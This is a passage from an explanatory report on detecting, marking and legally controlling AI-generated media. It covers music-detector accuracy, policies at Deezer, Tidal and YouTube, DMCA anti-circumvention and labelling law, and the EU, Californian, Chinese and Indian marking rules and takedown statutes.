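Matching only finds clips that someone has already listed, so for new material a site needs a detector that estimates, from the file alone, whether an AI model made it. Some of the best evidence on how well these detectors work comes from music, because streaming services now receive so many generated songs.

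Many music generators turn a compact internal description into sound in several stages, which leaves faint peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. A detector can learn to find these peaks. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, then at the French streaming service Deezer, reported 99.8% accuracy for detectors trained on real recordings and artificial reconstructions of them. They warned that such detectors might fail on altered sound or on generators they weren't trained on.

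Later experiments confirmed both concerns. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) describe detectors that are nearly perfect on unaltered songs but much worse after simple changes to the sound. One earlier detector's accuracy fell to between 1% and 3%. The detector they designed stays nearly perfect under the one kind of change they built it to withstand.

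New generators are just as troublesome for detectors. *IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026) introduced 12 generators to its detector one at a time. Before learning from a generator's songs, the detector caught an average of 57.2% of them, at a threshold that also flagged 5% of human music. The established detector used for comparison caught at most 27.4%. After learning from 25 songs by the new generator, the *IncrementDET* detector caught 93.2%.

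A streaming service couldn't use that threshold. If musicians delivered 90,000 human-made songs a day, the detector would wrongly flag 4,500 of them. At a stricter threshold, it would catch even fewer songs from new generators.

Du and colleagues also had to deal with false alarms adding up. Their system trains a separate classifier for each generator and flags a song if any of them responds. With 12 classifiers that each had a 5% false-positive rate and made independent mistakes, it would flag 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%, of human songs. To keep the total at 5%, each classifier can have a rate of only

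1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/12) ≈ 0.43%.

Every new generator therefore makes the thresholds for all the others slightly stricter.

López-Ayala and colleagues used their television recordings to test two detectors trained to recognise songs from one version of Suno. They measured F1, which combines the share of AI songs a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a perfect score of 1. Both detectors scored 0.99 on clean songs. On real television, one scored 0.19 and the other, trained on music mixed with speech, scored 0.47. Five detectors had agreed that clean copies of all the AI songs in the test were AI-generated, so the songs themselves weren't unusually hard to recognise.

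### Deezer, Tidal and YouTube

Streaming services have an easier job than services that monitor television, because distributors send them whole songs in good quality. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day in October 2026, more than half of all new songs on peak days. In August 2025, the figure was nearly 30,000 a day (Michigan Public, 2025).

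Deezer labels these songs and leaves them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. They account for only 1–3% of streams. A setting due by the end of 2026 would also let listeners exclude them from search results.

Deezer says its detector misses two in 1,000 AI songs and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 authentic ones. If Deezer receives 90,000 of each on a busy day, the detector would miss 180 AI songs and wrongly flag at most nine human ones. These error rates are low, but at that rate it would still wrongly flag up to about 3,300 human songs a year. The miss rate could also be much higher for new generators or altered songs, as the experiments above suggest, and fraudsters have a reason to use both.

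Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated songs in 2025 were fraudulent. It pays no royalties for fraudulent streams of any song, however the song was made. This removes much of the motive for mass uploads without Deezer having to accuse any musician of using AI.

Tidal, another streaming service, has gone further. In June 2026 it said it would label fully AI-generated songs and stop paying royalties on them. On 24 November it announced that it would reject such songs from 9 December and remove those already on the service. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, reported that these songs made up 43% of those Tidal had received in the previous 90 days and that it would delete 29 million, while Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, put the number to be deleted at about 27 million. Songs made with some help from AI can stay.

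Most listeners won't notice, since 96% of the AI songs had never been played, but musicians will be affected when the detector wrongly flags their songs. If a service checked 100 million human-made songs with an error rate of one in 10,000, it would wrongly flag 10,000. A wrongly flagged song would lose recommendations on Deezer and could be removed from Tidal altogether.

Some musicians have already had to defend themselves against suspicions that they used AI. In April 2026 TuneCore, a company that delivers independent musicians' songs to streaming services, suspected the American metal band Zao, which had worked with it for more than ten years, of using generative AI. After struggling to reach a person at the company, the band published its recording project to prove that it had not, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026). TuneCore also flagged a song by the Jamaican dancehall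 singer Papa Michigan, who responded by showing the studio and the musicians who had played on it, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026).

Both could produce evidence because they had recorded with other people in a studio. Someone who makes electronic music alone in a bedroom might have only a project file. King (2026), in *Human Enough?*, warned that platforms can harm independent artists by treating a detector's estimate as conclusive.

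YouTube's approach is gentler. Since May 2026 it has automatically labelled videos when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use and the creator hasn't disclosed any. The label doesn't affect recommendations or earnings, and creators can change it if they think it is wrong, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. They can't remove it if they used YouTube's own AI tools or if the file's C2PA record says that AI generated all of it. YouTube gave no error rate for the detection.

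This arrangement is sensible for honest creators, who can correct a mistake at once. It is less useful for the 20-second clip, because if the clip has lost its signed record, its maker can dispute a correct label as easily as an incorrect one.

YouTube's likeness detection may help the clip's subject more. It looks for AI-generated versions of an enrolled person's face, so that the person can ask YouTube to remove them. It is now open to all eligible creators aged 18 and over, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*. It doesn't depend on identifying the AI service that made the clip, but the clip's subject has to enrol and may not be a YouTube creator.

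### Marks that identify the leaker

Film studios put forensic marks in the unreleased films they send to award voters and reviewers. The marks show whose copy leaked, though they don't prevent copying. In early 2004, films sent to Oscar voters appeared online. Marks in the copies led investigators to the actor Carmine Caridi, who had been sending his videotapes to an acquaintance. The Academy that awards the Oscars expelled him, and a court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000.

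Digital cinemas embed a hidden message in every screening. The studios' specification requires at least 35 bits, with 16 for the time and 19 for the place. Sixteen bits are enough to number every quarter of an hour in a year, and 19 bits can identify 524,288 projection systems. If someone films the screen, the message can be used to identify where and when the copy was made, but not the seat it was filmed from.

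Tracing worked in Caridi's case because the Academy knew its members by name and could penalize them. An AI service could give each of a billion accounts a unique number using 30 bits, but the number doesn't identify users if they signed up with a throwaway e-mail address. A paid account is a better lead. Someone may still have stolen its password, so a match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove guilt.

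For the unpublished draft of the running clip, a forensic mark would add little to a good index, which already records the account that made each clip. The mark would be more useful once other people could watch the clip. Any viewer could record it, and the service could identify which one did only if it had sent each viewer a differently marked copy. The threat of being identified should mostly deter subscribers who want to keep their accounts.

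### Models and messages beyond the servers' reach

A person who runs an open-weight model at home sends no request to a company, so nobody else can refuse the prompt, ask for consent, count the attempts or index the result. Withdrawing the model doesn't stop this use, as Stability AI found, because people keep their copies.

Controls at upload still apply, since a site can examine a file wherever it came from. Open-weight models make detectors easier to train, because developers can generate as many examples as they like. Du and colleagues needed only 25 songs to train a detector on a new generator. But anyone with a copy of the model can also alter it, so examples from the published version may not be enough.

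Someone who would rather generate media on a website than on a home computer can look for a rival service with fewer rules, so a refusal by one company only delays a determined user. How easily people can make restricted media on the largest services still matters, as Grok's image editing on X showed.

End-to-end encrypted messaging apps have no useful upload check. Only the sender's and recipients' devices have the keys, so the company can't inspect the clips that pass through its servers. A recipient can report a clip, and the sender's phone could check it before sending, but a check on the phone is another client-side restriction. A clip usually needs a public site to reach millions of people, so upload controls there can still limit its spread. But a fake video sent to one employer or one school class may do all its harm without ever reaching a public site.

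### Privacy and the power of a few companies

A company has to examine people's material to refuse, index or match it. An index linked to accounts is also a record of everything each customer has made, including private jokes, drafts and political satire. The company may not be free to delete that record. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

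Services can reduce this risk by storing fingerprints instead of videos, deleting them after a fixed period, and requiring a legal order before they reveal an account. Each measure has a drawback. With deletion, for example, a clip that resurfaces during an election two years later may no longer be in the index. StopNCII collects far less because it needs only the fingerprints of images that people have chosen to report.

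A few companies also decide what counts as acceptable. Bandcamp banned AI-generated music in January 2026, while Apple Music relies on artists and labels to disclose it. Spotify has removed 75 million AI songs, Giella reported. These differences give musicians some choice, but an independent musician often reaches all the services through a single distributor, and if that distributor refuses a song, it can be shut out of every service. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies. This spreads a good tool, but if many services adopt it and one flags a song by mistake, the others probably will too.

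Matching can't establish who owns the material, even when the match is accurate. The musician Samantha Shokin recorded a Bulgarian folk song during the pandemic and put it on YouTube. An AI music company later claimed copyright over her recording and got the video removed, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording*.

A quick appeal to a person who can reverse the decision would help with many of these mistakes. Publishing how many appeals succeed would also help, because a detector's error rate on test songs is a poor guide to how often it wrongly blocks musicians. Platforms can tolerate more errors when the only consequence is a label that the creator can correct, but they should require stronger evidence before deleting anything.

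Listeners can also run a detector themselves. According to UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?*, scientists at the University of Chicago have built a browser extension called Quicksilver that analyses a song as it plays, without uploading the sound. The user has no reason to disable it, and if it makes a mistake, the song stays available to everyone else.

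## Does the law protect a lock on AI-generated media?

When Johansen's program appeared in 1999, the film studios couldn't repair the encryption on the DVDs they had already sold, so they went to court under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress had passed in 1998. The Act implemented two treaties from 1996 that obliged countries to prevent people from circumventing the technical protection on copyrighted works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*.

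The law could then protect DRM even where the encryption was weak. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the defendants argued that the DVD's encryption was too easy to break to count as an effective control. Judge Lewis Kaplan of the Southern District of New York rejected this argument because the legal definition depends on what a lock does in ordinary use, not on how strong it is.

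### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of the DMCA treats a lock on access differently from a lock on copying.

| | Lock on access (controls who can open the work) | Lock on copying (lets people watch or listen but not save) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking it | Forbidden | Not forbidden by section 1201 |
| Supplying tools to break it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Someone who breaks a lock on copying may still infringe copyright by making the copy, but fair use permits some copies. The statute, as published in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, lets an injured party claim $200 to $2,500 per violation without proving a loss. Anyone who breaks the law wilfully and for profit risks up to five years in prison for a first offence.

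Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt people who need to break an access lock for a lawful purpose. These exemptions don't cover tools, so a teacher with an exemption may break the lock, but nobody may sell the teacher a program to do it.

Section 1201 doesn't require manufacturers to make phones or computers that respond to copy protection, so a phone maker can lawfully ignore an app's request to block screenshots. Congress made one exception, for analog video recorders, which had to respond to a signal used on commercial tapes. That rule exempted camcorders recording through the lens, which left people free to film a screen.

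### What the DVD case achieved

One defendant, Eric Corley, published a hackers' magazine and had posted Johansen's program on its website. Kaplan ruled that both posting the program and knowingly linking to other sites that offered it violated section 1201. He also rejected the argument that the ban violated free speech. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001.

By then the court could no longer contain the program. Hundreds of websites carried it by the end of 1999, and many ignored the studios' letters, according to a case note by SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation for software law. This is the main evidence for von Lohmann's view that the law did little to keep copies off the internet.

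Digital Law Online, an internet treatise, reasonably argues that section 1201 works without stopping every circumvention tool, by making the tools hard for ordinary people to find and keeping them from seeming legitimate. The American company 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops until a federal court in California stopped it in 2004. Apple's iTunes could copy any CD, but Apple never added the same feature for DVDs.

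A ban on tools should matter more for AI-generated clips than it did for films, since each user has to extract their own clip. But that depends on whether section 1201 covers the clips and the locks that AI services use.

### Whether a free stream has a lock on it

A missing download button probably isn't a lock in the legal sense, since a user doesn't have to get past anything to play the clip. Screenshot blocking looks like a lock on copying rather than access, because the viewer can already see the picture. Encrypted playback is the most likely of the three to count as a lock on access, as DVD encryption did.

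Streams that anyone can play without paying are harder to classify. American courts are now considering them in a group of lawsuits that accuse AI companies of copying. YouTube lets the public play songs but scrambles the address of the media file with a code that changes periodically. Record companies call this a lock on access. The AI companies say it is at most a lock on copying, which anyone may break without violating section 1201.

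The oldest of these disputes involves Yout, a website that saves YouTube streams. Yout asked a Connecticut court to declare its service lawful and lost in 2022 because it failed to show that it doesn't circumvent YouTube's protection (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). An appeals court heard the case in February 2024, and the judges questioned whether YouTube uses such protection at all (Law360, *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc.*). The appeals court still hadn't ruled by April 2026.

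In May 2025, during the record companies' copyright lawsuit, Suno disclosed that it had downloaded training songs from YouTube. That September, Universal and Sony asked to add a claim under section 1201. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025), Suno objected that they were confusing "accessing" songs with "copying" them.

On 18 August 2026, Judge Dennis Saylor allowed the new claim. His order in the District of Massachusetts' *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Suno Inc* (2026) draws three principles from earlier cases, and each of them matters to an AI service that wants to lock its own media:

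- A lock can control access even if many people have permission to get in. Saylor observed that DVD encryption wouldn't stop being an access lock if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.
- A lock doesn't control access if people can readily reach the work by another route. An earlier court compared this to locking the back door of a house and leaving the front door unlocked. An AI service that encrypts clips in its app but sends them unencrypted to its website would have this problem.
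- Using the approved process isn't circumvention, even for someone with no permission to use it. In a 2004 case, a company that had entered a website with somebody else's password hadn't broken section 1201.

The last principle suggests that filming a screen isn't circumvention either, because the person filming plays the clip in the approved app and leaves its encryption intact.

Saylor didn't decide whether Suno had broken the law. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation. Saylor wanted evidence about how YouTube plays a video and how the copying tools work. Judge Alvin Hellerstein had taken much the same position in April in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Uncharted Labs, Inc.* (2026), a case against Udio in the Southern District of New York.

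Courts have also let other plaintiffs' claims proceed. Two days after the record companies' ruling, Saylor let independent artists pursue a similar claim against Suno (Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*). In October, video makers' claims survived against ByteDance (Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*) and Apple (MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026)). The case against the video generator Runway is also going ahead (Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

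Courts have rejected weaker claims. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that OpenAI hadn't circumvented anything by ignoring robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. A request that users not record a clip would presumably fail the same way. In July 2026, another judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against a company that copied its search results, though Google may refile, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*.

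Saylor refused to add about 61,000 recordings to the original 560, so the record companies filed a second lawsuit against Suno over 60,202 of them. In its October answer, Suno again admitted taking training audio from YouTube but denied that this was unlawful, and argued that any copying was fair use (PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026)). The next day, the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno over 1,050 compositions, also alleging that Suno had copied them from YouTube (PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026)).

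If a court counted each of the 60,202 recordings as one act of circumvention, section 1201 damages would come to between $12 million and $151 million. Ordinary copyright damages could be much larger, at up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $9 billion here. The circumvention claim is probably more valuable as a fallback, because Kaplan held in the DVD case that fair use is no defence to a section 1201 claim. The record companies might therefore still win on circumvention if a court decided that the training was fair use.

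Suno's terms forbid users to save its streams. But if the courts accept its defence that a song anyone can play has no lock on access, Suno will find it harder to use section 1201 against a user who saves its songs.

### Whether the clip has a copyright

Section 1201 covers only locks on "a work protected under this title", meaning a copyrighted work. Stoel Rives' *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* points out that the section doesn't apply to access controls on public domain material, such as Shakespeare's plays. This limit could matter a great deal for AI output.

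American copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture listing his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler's case didn't settle how much a person using an AI tool must contribute to count as the author. Jason Allen's lawsuit raises that question more directly. He sued in Colorado in 2024 over a picture he had made with at least 624 prompts.

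The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to be its author. Its example was a prompt for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt left the cat's breed, pose and expression to the model, which also added a human hand holding the newspaper. But people can have a copyright in their own material if it remains visible or audible in the output, and in their creative editing or arrangement of the output.

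If the 20-second clip came from a single written prompt, the Copyright Office would probably refuse to register it. Breaking the service's encryption to save it would then not violate section 1201, however strong the encryption was. The answer could change if the clip included a hit song or a photograph that the user had uploaded, since those have their own copyrights. Showing a person's face would not change the answer, because nobody can hold a copyright in a face.

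The toolmaker is in a different position from the user. If the service protects its clips with the same DRM that film companies use, a program designed to break that DRM is also a tool for getting at copyrighted films. Supplying it would be illegal even if some customers used it only on clips with no copyright. If a lock protected only clips made from a single prompt, section 1201 might not cover it.

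A user who writes a song's lyrics and substantially rearranges the AI-generated music has a copyright in the words and probably in the arrangement, but not in the raw output. The file therefore contains a protected work, so a stranger who broke its encryption could violate section 1201.

The law is harder to use against the user, because circumvention means getting past a lock "without the authority of the copyright owner", and the user may be that owner. The service could argue that its terms transfer the copyright or that the file contains other protected material, but without such an argument it would be trying to use copyright law to keep copyright owners from their own songs.

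**A remix containing a licensed recording** involves two existing copyrights, the record company's in the recording and somebody's in the composition. If the remix is encrypted and plays only in an approved app, section 1201 should apply much as it does to a film. Users can't claim to have the owner's authority, because the record company agreed to listening inside the app and not to export. Udio's planned Starstruck service fits this description well. Its users would start from an existing song, so the composition would usually be protected even if AI had generated every sound.

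No American court appears to have ruled on any of these three situations. The reasoning about the remix is the safest because it depends least on AI. Courts have hardly considered what happens when one lock covers both protected and unprotected material, as it does with the song.

### The EU and Britain

European law is more favourable to locks. A 2001 EU directive forbids breaking locks on copying as well as on access, and Britain kept its version of these rules after leaving the EU. Suno's argument in Massachusetts would therefore be less useful in Europe. In 2023, a Hamburg court ruled that YouTube's scrambling was an effective protection measure. In July 2026, a Munich court ruled largely against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, and found that Suno had downloaded songs from streams for training. That judgment isn't final, according to CMS's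 *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Case Tracker*.

The EU, like the United States, expects a copyrighted work to reflect a person's creative choices. In 2023 a Prague court refused to protect a picture made from a prompt. But European law also gives the producers of sound recordings and films separate rights that don't require creativity, and the directive protects locks on those too. A generated song might therefore qualify as a recording even if it had no human author. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who generates a song counts as its producer, and the EU's highest court doesn't appear to have ruled on this.

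British law goes furthest, because it allows copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author. It counts whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work's creation as its author. For the 20-second clip, that could be the user who wrote the prompt or the company that built the service. A 2006 ruling about a pool video game favoured the programmer over the player, even though the player's shots determined what appeared on screen. If courts treated AI services the same way, the company would own the clip and could enforce the lock against the user who requested it. The government has proposed abolishing this kind of copyright, which few people seem to have relied on.

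### Removing a label

The user in the running example wants to remove the label, which is a separate matter from breaking a lock. Section 1202 of the DMCA prohibits removing "copyright management information" from a work. Under the statute, this includes the title, the names of the author, owner and performers, the terms of use, and numbers or links that refer to them. Damages are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, ten times higher than for circumvention.

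A logo that reads only "AI-generated" conveys none of the information on this list. A signed record that names the creator and sets conditions for using the clip might qualify, and so might an invisible watermark whose number leads to such a record. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals similarly held in *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated* that a web address can count, but only if it clearly conveys the kind of information that the statute lists. Section 1202 excludes information that identifies the user of a work, so a forensic mark that shows who received a copy wouldn't count.

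Section 1202 protects even a qualifying label only against a person who removes it intentionally and knows, or has good reason to know, that removing it will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement. The user with the 20-second clip wants to hide that the video is synthetic. If the clip has no copyright, there is no infringement to help or hide, so the section doesn't apply.

The same test probably protects social networks that strip records from every file they compress. In *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a photographer's lawsuit against the picture agency, a federal appeals court found no evidence that the company had the required knowledge or intent, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center. Courts may have applied a less demanding standard in some AI cases. Bersh (2026) argued in *Beyond Infringement* that courts have applied the intent requirement too weakly.

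Programmers sued over AI output under section 1202, alleging that GitHub's coding assistant sometimes reproduced their code without the authors' names and licence terms. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that the assistant hasn't removed anything, because it creates new works that never contained this information. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision on behalf of EFF, which had filed a brief in the case. The ruling doesn't settle whether a screen recording "removes" a signed record, because a recording is a copy of an existing clip.

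Section 1202 also doesn't ban tools. The websites that erased Sora's logo weren't breaking a lock on access or copying, so the tool ban in section 1201 doesn't fit them well either. Some newer laws deal with AI labels directly and don't depend on copyright.

### Terms of service

A service can forbid copying in its terms even when nobody owns a copyright in the clip. ProCD, an American company, relied on such terms in the 1990s to protect a database compiled from more than 3,000 telephone directories. It assumed in court that it had no copyright in the listings. A customer had bought the consumer version and resold the data online, and a federal appeals court enforced the licence that came in the box. The judge added that the licence wouldn't bind someone who found a copy on the street.

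Other courts have been less willing to let a contract substitute for copyright. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it doesn't own, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that copyright law overrode the claim, because Genius was in effect trying to enforce a right against copying. An AI service suing over a clip with no copyright might face the same objection.

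Most services wouldn't need to sue a customer because they can close the account, but that hardly deters someone who wanted only one clip. After the user in the running example posts the clip, people who never agreed to the service's terms can download and repost it. The person shown in the clip hasn't agreed to the terms either, and would usually have no right to enforce them.

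## What can the law do about copies already in circulation?

The person shown in the 20-second clip usually has no copyright in it and no contract with the service that made it. Several newer laws don't depend on either. Some require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and China also forbids removing the marks. Other laws let the person shown demand a clip's removal or claim compensation.

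### Laws that require marks

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest marking rule. Article 50 requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark synthetic images, video, sound and text so that software can recognise them as artificial. Deployers, who use those systems professionally, must tell the audience that a deepfake they publish is artificial. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the definition of a deepfake is wide enough to cover realistic depictions of people who don't exist, regardless of the publisher's intention.

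These duties began on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add marks. Nobody has to mark media made before August.

Suppose the user in the running example lives in France and posts the clip to amuse friends. The service had to mark the clip, but the user doesn't have to tell anyone that it is synthetic. The Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give deepfakes on social media as an example. The site that hosts the clip has no duty under Article 50 either. The Commission only "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks, although the EU's separate law on online platforms may require more of them. The clip can therefore reach viewers without a label and without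 anyone breaking Article 50.

If a user regularly earns money from an account, the European Commission counts posting a deepfake there as professional, and the user must disclose the deepfake clearly. A notice isn't enough if it's hidden in a menu, or if it appears only at the start of a video that people are likely to begin watching halfway through.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in June 2026. The code generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is sufficient, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. By 18 November, the Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney, Suno or Udio. Those four still have to obey the law, must explain to regulators how they do so, and can expect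 more requests for information.

An open-source licence doesn't exempt a complete AI system from the marking duty in Article 50, but a company that publishes only an open-weight model, without a program built around it, has no such duty. The Commission encourages these companies to build marking into the model anyway. Someone who turns the model into a product becomes a provider and must add marks.

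California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* explains that it applies to image, video and audio services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put hidden data about origin in every file, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The visible label is optional, so Google can let people switch off its logo without breaching this part of the Act.

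A 2025 amendment extends the Act to large platforms from 1 January 2027. They will have to look for origin data that follows a recognised standard, show it to users and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly removing it. The amendment targets the routine loss of signed records at upload.

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. AI services must put a hidden label in each file's metadata and add a visible one where the material could mislead the public. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label, warn viewers, and ask users to declare synthetic posts.

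India's rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people make such media must label it prominently, embed lasting origin data where feasible, and prevent users from removing the label or the data through the service. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and take reasonable steps to check the answer.

| | Who must add marks | What they must mark | Must platforms keep the mark? | Penalty |
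|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of AI systems; professional users must disclose deepfakes | Images, video, sound and text | No, only encouraged under Article 50 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | AI services with over a million monthly users | Images, video and sound | Yes, from January 2027, where feasible | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
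| China | AI services | Images, video, sound, text and virtual scenes | Must check for it and warn viewers | Set by other laws |
| India | Services for making synthetic media | Realistic synthetic images, video and sound | Yes; large platforms must also check uploads | Possible loss of legal protection for users' posts |

The EU's maximum fine depends heavily on company size. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, it would be €300 million. For small companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000. That protects honest small businesses, but it also limits the fine for a small company that deliberately ignores the rule. Regulators can also order a system off the market, which may worry such a company more.

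Anyone affected can complain to a national regulator, so the person in the clip could report a service that adds no marks, but a fine wouldn't remove the clip. As of 5 December 2026, the rule has covered older systems for only three days, so there is no enforcement record to judge it by.

### China's ban on removing labels

A duty on AI companies to mark their output doesn't restrain the person who removes the mark. Article 10 of China's measures forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a required label, or to supply tools or services for doing so.

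The user in the running example would break this rule by erasing the label to deceive people, and so would a website that knowingly erased it for them. The word "maliciously" exempts someone who removes a label by accident, for instance by cropping a picture. But sellers of removal tools could also argue that they aren't acting maliciously, and some describe their products as ordinary photo-editing tools.

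The *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Guangzhou newspaper, tested the system in June 2026. Its reporters generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several social platforms without declaring that they were made with AI. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) reports that every platform labelled the original pictures within ten minutes. The reporters then paid for a service that promised to remove the label and posted the pictures again. No labels appeared, not even on a picture that had originally carried a visible "AI-generated" mark.

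Most sellers on second-hand marketplaces charged between 1 and 10 yuan, or roughly 15 cents to $1.50. The invented jewellery brand gained a few followers within days. One person asked how to buy the earrings, and another proposed working together.

The newspaper gave no count of pictures or platforms, so its test can't show how often removal succeeds. It does show that people could easily buy the service on an ordinary marketplace eight weeks into a four-month campaign against this trade by China's internet regulator. 尹 reported that the regulator had already punished some sellers and tutorial writers, but didn't say how many.

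Specialists told the newspaper that platforms rely on quick checks because examining every upload thoroughly would cost too much and slow down posting. One said a proper invisible watermark would have survived the treatment. If so, the platforms' checking was as weak as the marks. A platform could limit costs by thoroughly checking only the posts that start to spread.

Article 10 sets no fine, and Article 13 leaves punishment to whichever other laws apply. A lawyer interviewed for the article said that advertising a tool as a way to evade AI detection would count against the seller, and that knowingly helping fraudsters could be a crime in serious cases.

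The ban could be useful even if it only made these tools harder to find. American courts removed one DVD-copying program from ordinary shops, though they never got rid of such programs altogether. Someone who now buys a tool for five yuan on a familiar marketplace might not look for it on an obscure foreign website, although a professional fraudster would.

Europe relies more on contracts. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that a draft of the European code expected providers to discourage the removal of labels through their terms of use. Those terms bind the service's customers, but not a stranger who downloads a clip and erases its label. In the United States, the copyright rule on removing information from a work probably doesn't cover a plain "AI" label.

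### Taking down an intimate clip

If the 20-second clip is sexual, a label does little for the person in it, who needs the copies removed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law signed in May 2025, lets that person demand removal without identifying whoever made the clip.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Some conditions and exceptions apply, for example for matters of public concern.

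Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to accept removal requests. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the clip, state in good faith that the person shown didn't consent, and give contact details. The site must remove the clip within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek penalties from sites that don't comply.

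To request removal, the person in the clip doesn't need to prove who made it, own a copyright or know which AI tool its maker used. But they have to find the clip first, and they may have to send a separate request to every site that hosts it. An edited copy may not count as identical.

Copies can also spread widely within 48 hours. If their number doubled every six hours, as in the earlier file-sharing example, ten copies would double eight times before the deadline and become 2,560. India's 2026 rules set a two-hour limit for complaints about intimate images, during which ten copies would grow to about 13. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of a shorter deadline, because the countdown starts only when the victim complains, and the clip may have been online for weeks by then.

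The criminal provisions of the American law took effect in 2025. In April 2026, an Ohio man became the first person convicted under them, after pleading guilty to offences that included publishing AI-generated sexual images of people he knew. He had also harassed his victims directly, so investigators had more evidence than an anonymous upload.

The conviction didn't give his victims compensation under the Act. The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill, would let people sue those who make or share sexual deepfakes of them, with damages starting at $150,000. The Senate passed one version in 2024, but the House of Representatives let it lapse. In January 2026, during the scandal over Grok, the Senate passed a new version without objection. If the House doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will have to start again.

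DEFIANCE would help most against a known offender with money, such as a former partner or a company. The user with the running clip might be a student with no job or savings, and the victim may never collect a large award from someone like that.

### Clips that aren't sexual

If the example clip shows its subject insulting a colleague or endorsing a product, the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't apply. The subject may be able to sue for defamation, or under state laws against using someone's likeness commercially without consent. But these claims are slow and vary by state.

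The NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over realistic digital copies of a person's voice and appearance. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised copies on request, and some would also have to use fingerprints to block further uploads of the same material. The bill would fit the clip much better than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, unless the clip was satire, which the bill exempts along with news, documentaries and similar uses.

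Denmark's government proposed something similar in 2025, as a change to its copyright law. It would let people object when somebody shared a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without permission, and the right would last until 50 years after their death. Satire and parody would generally remain lawful. The change was originally due to take effect on 31 March 2026.

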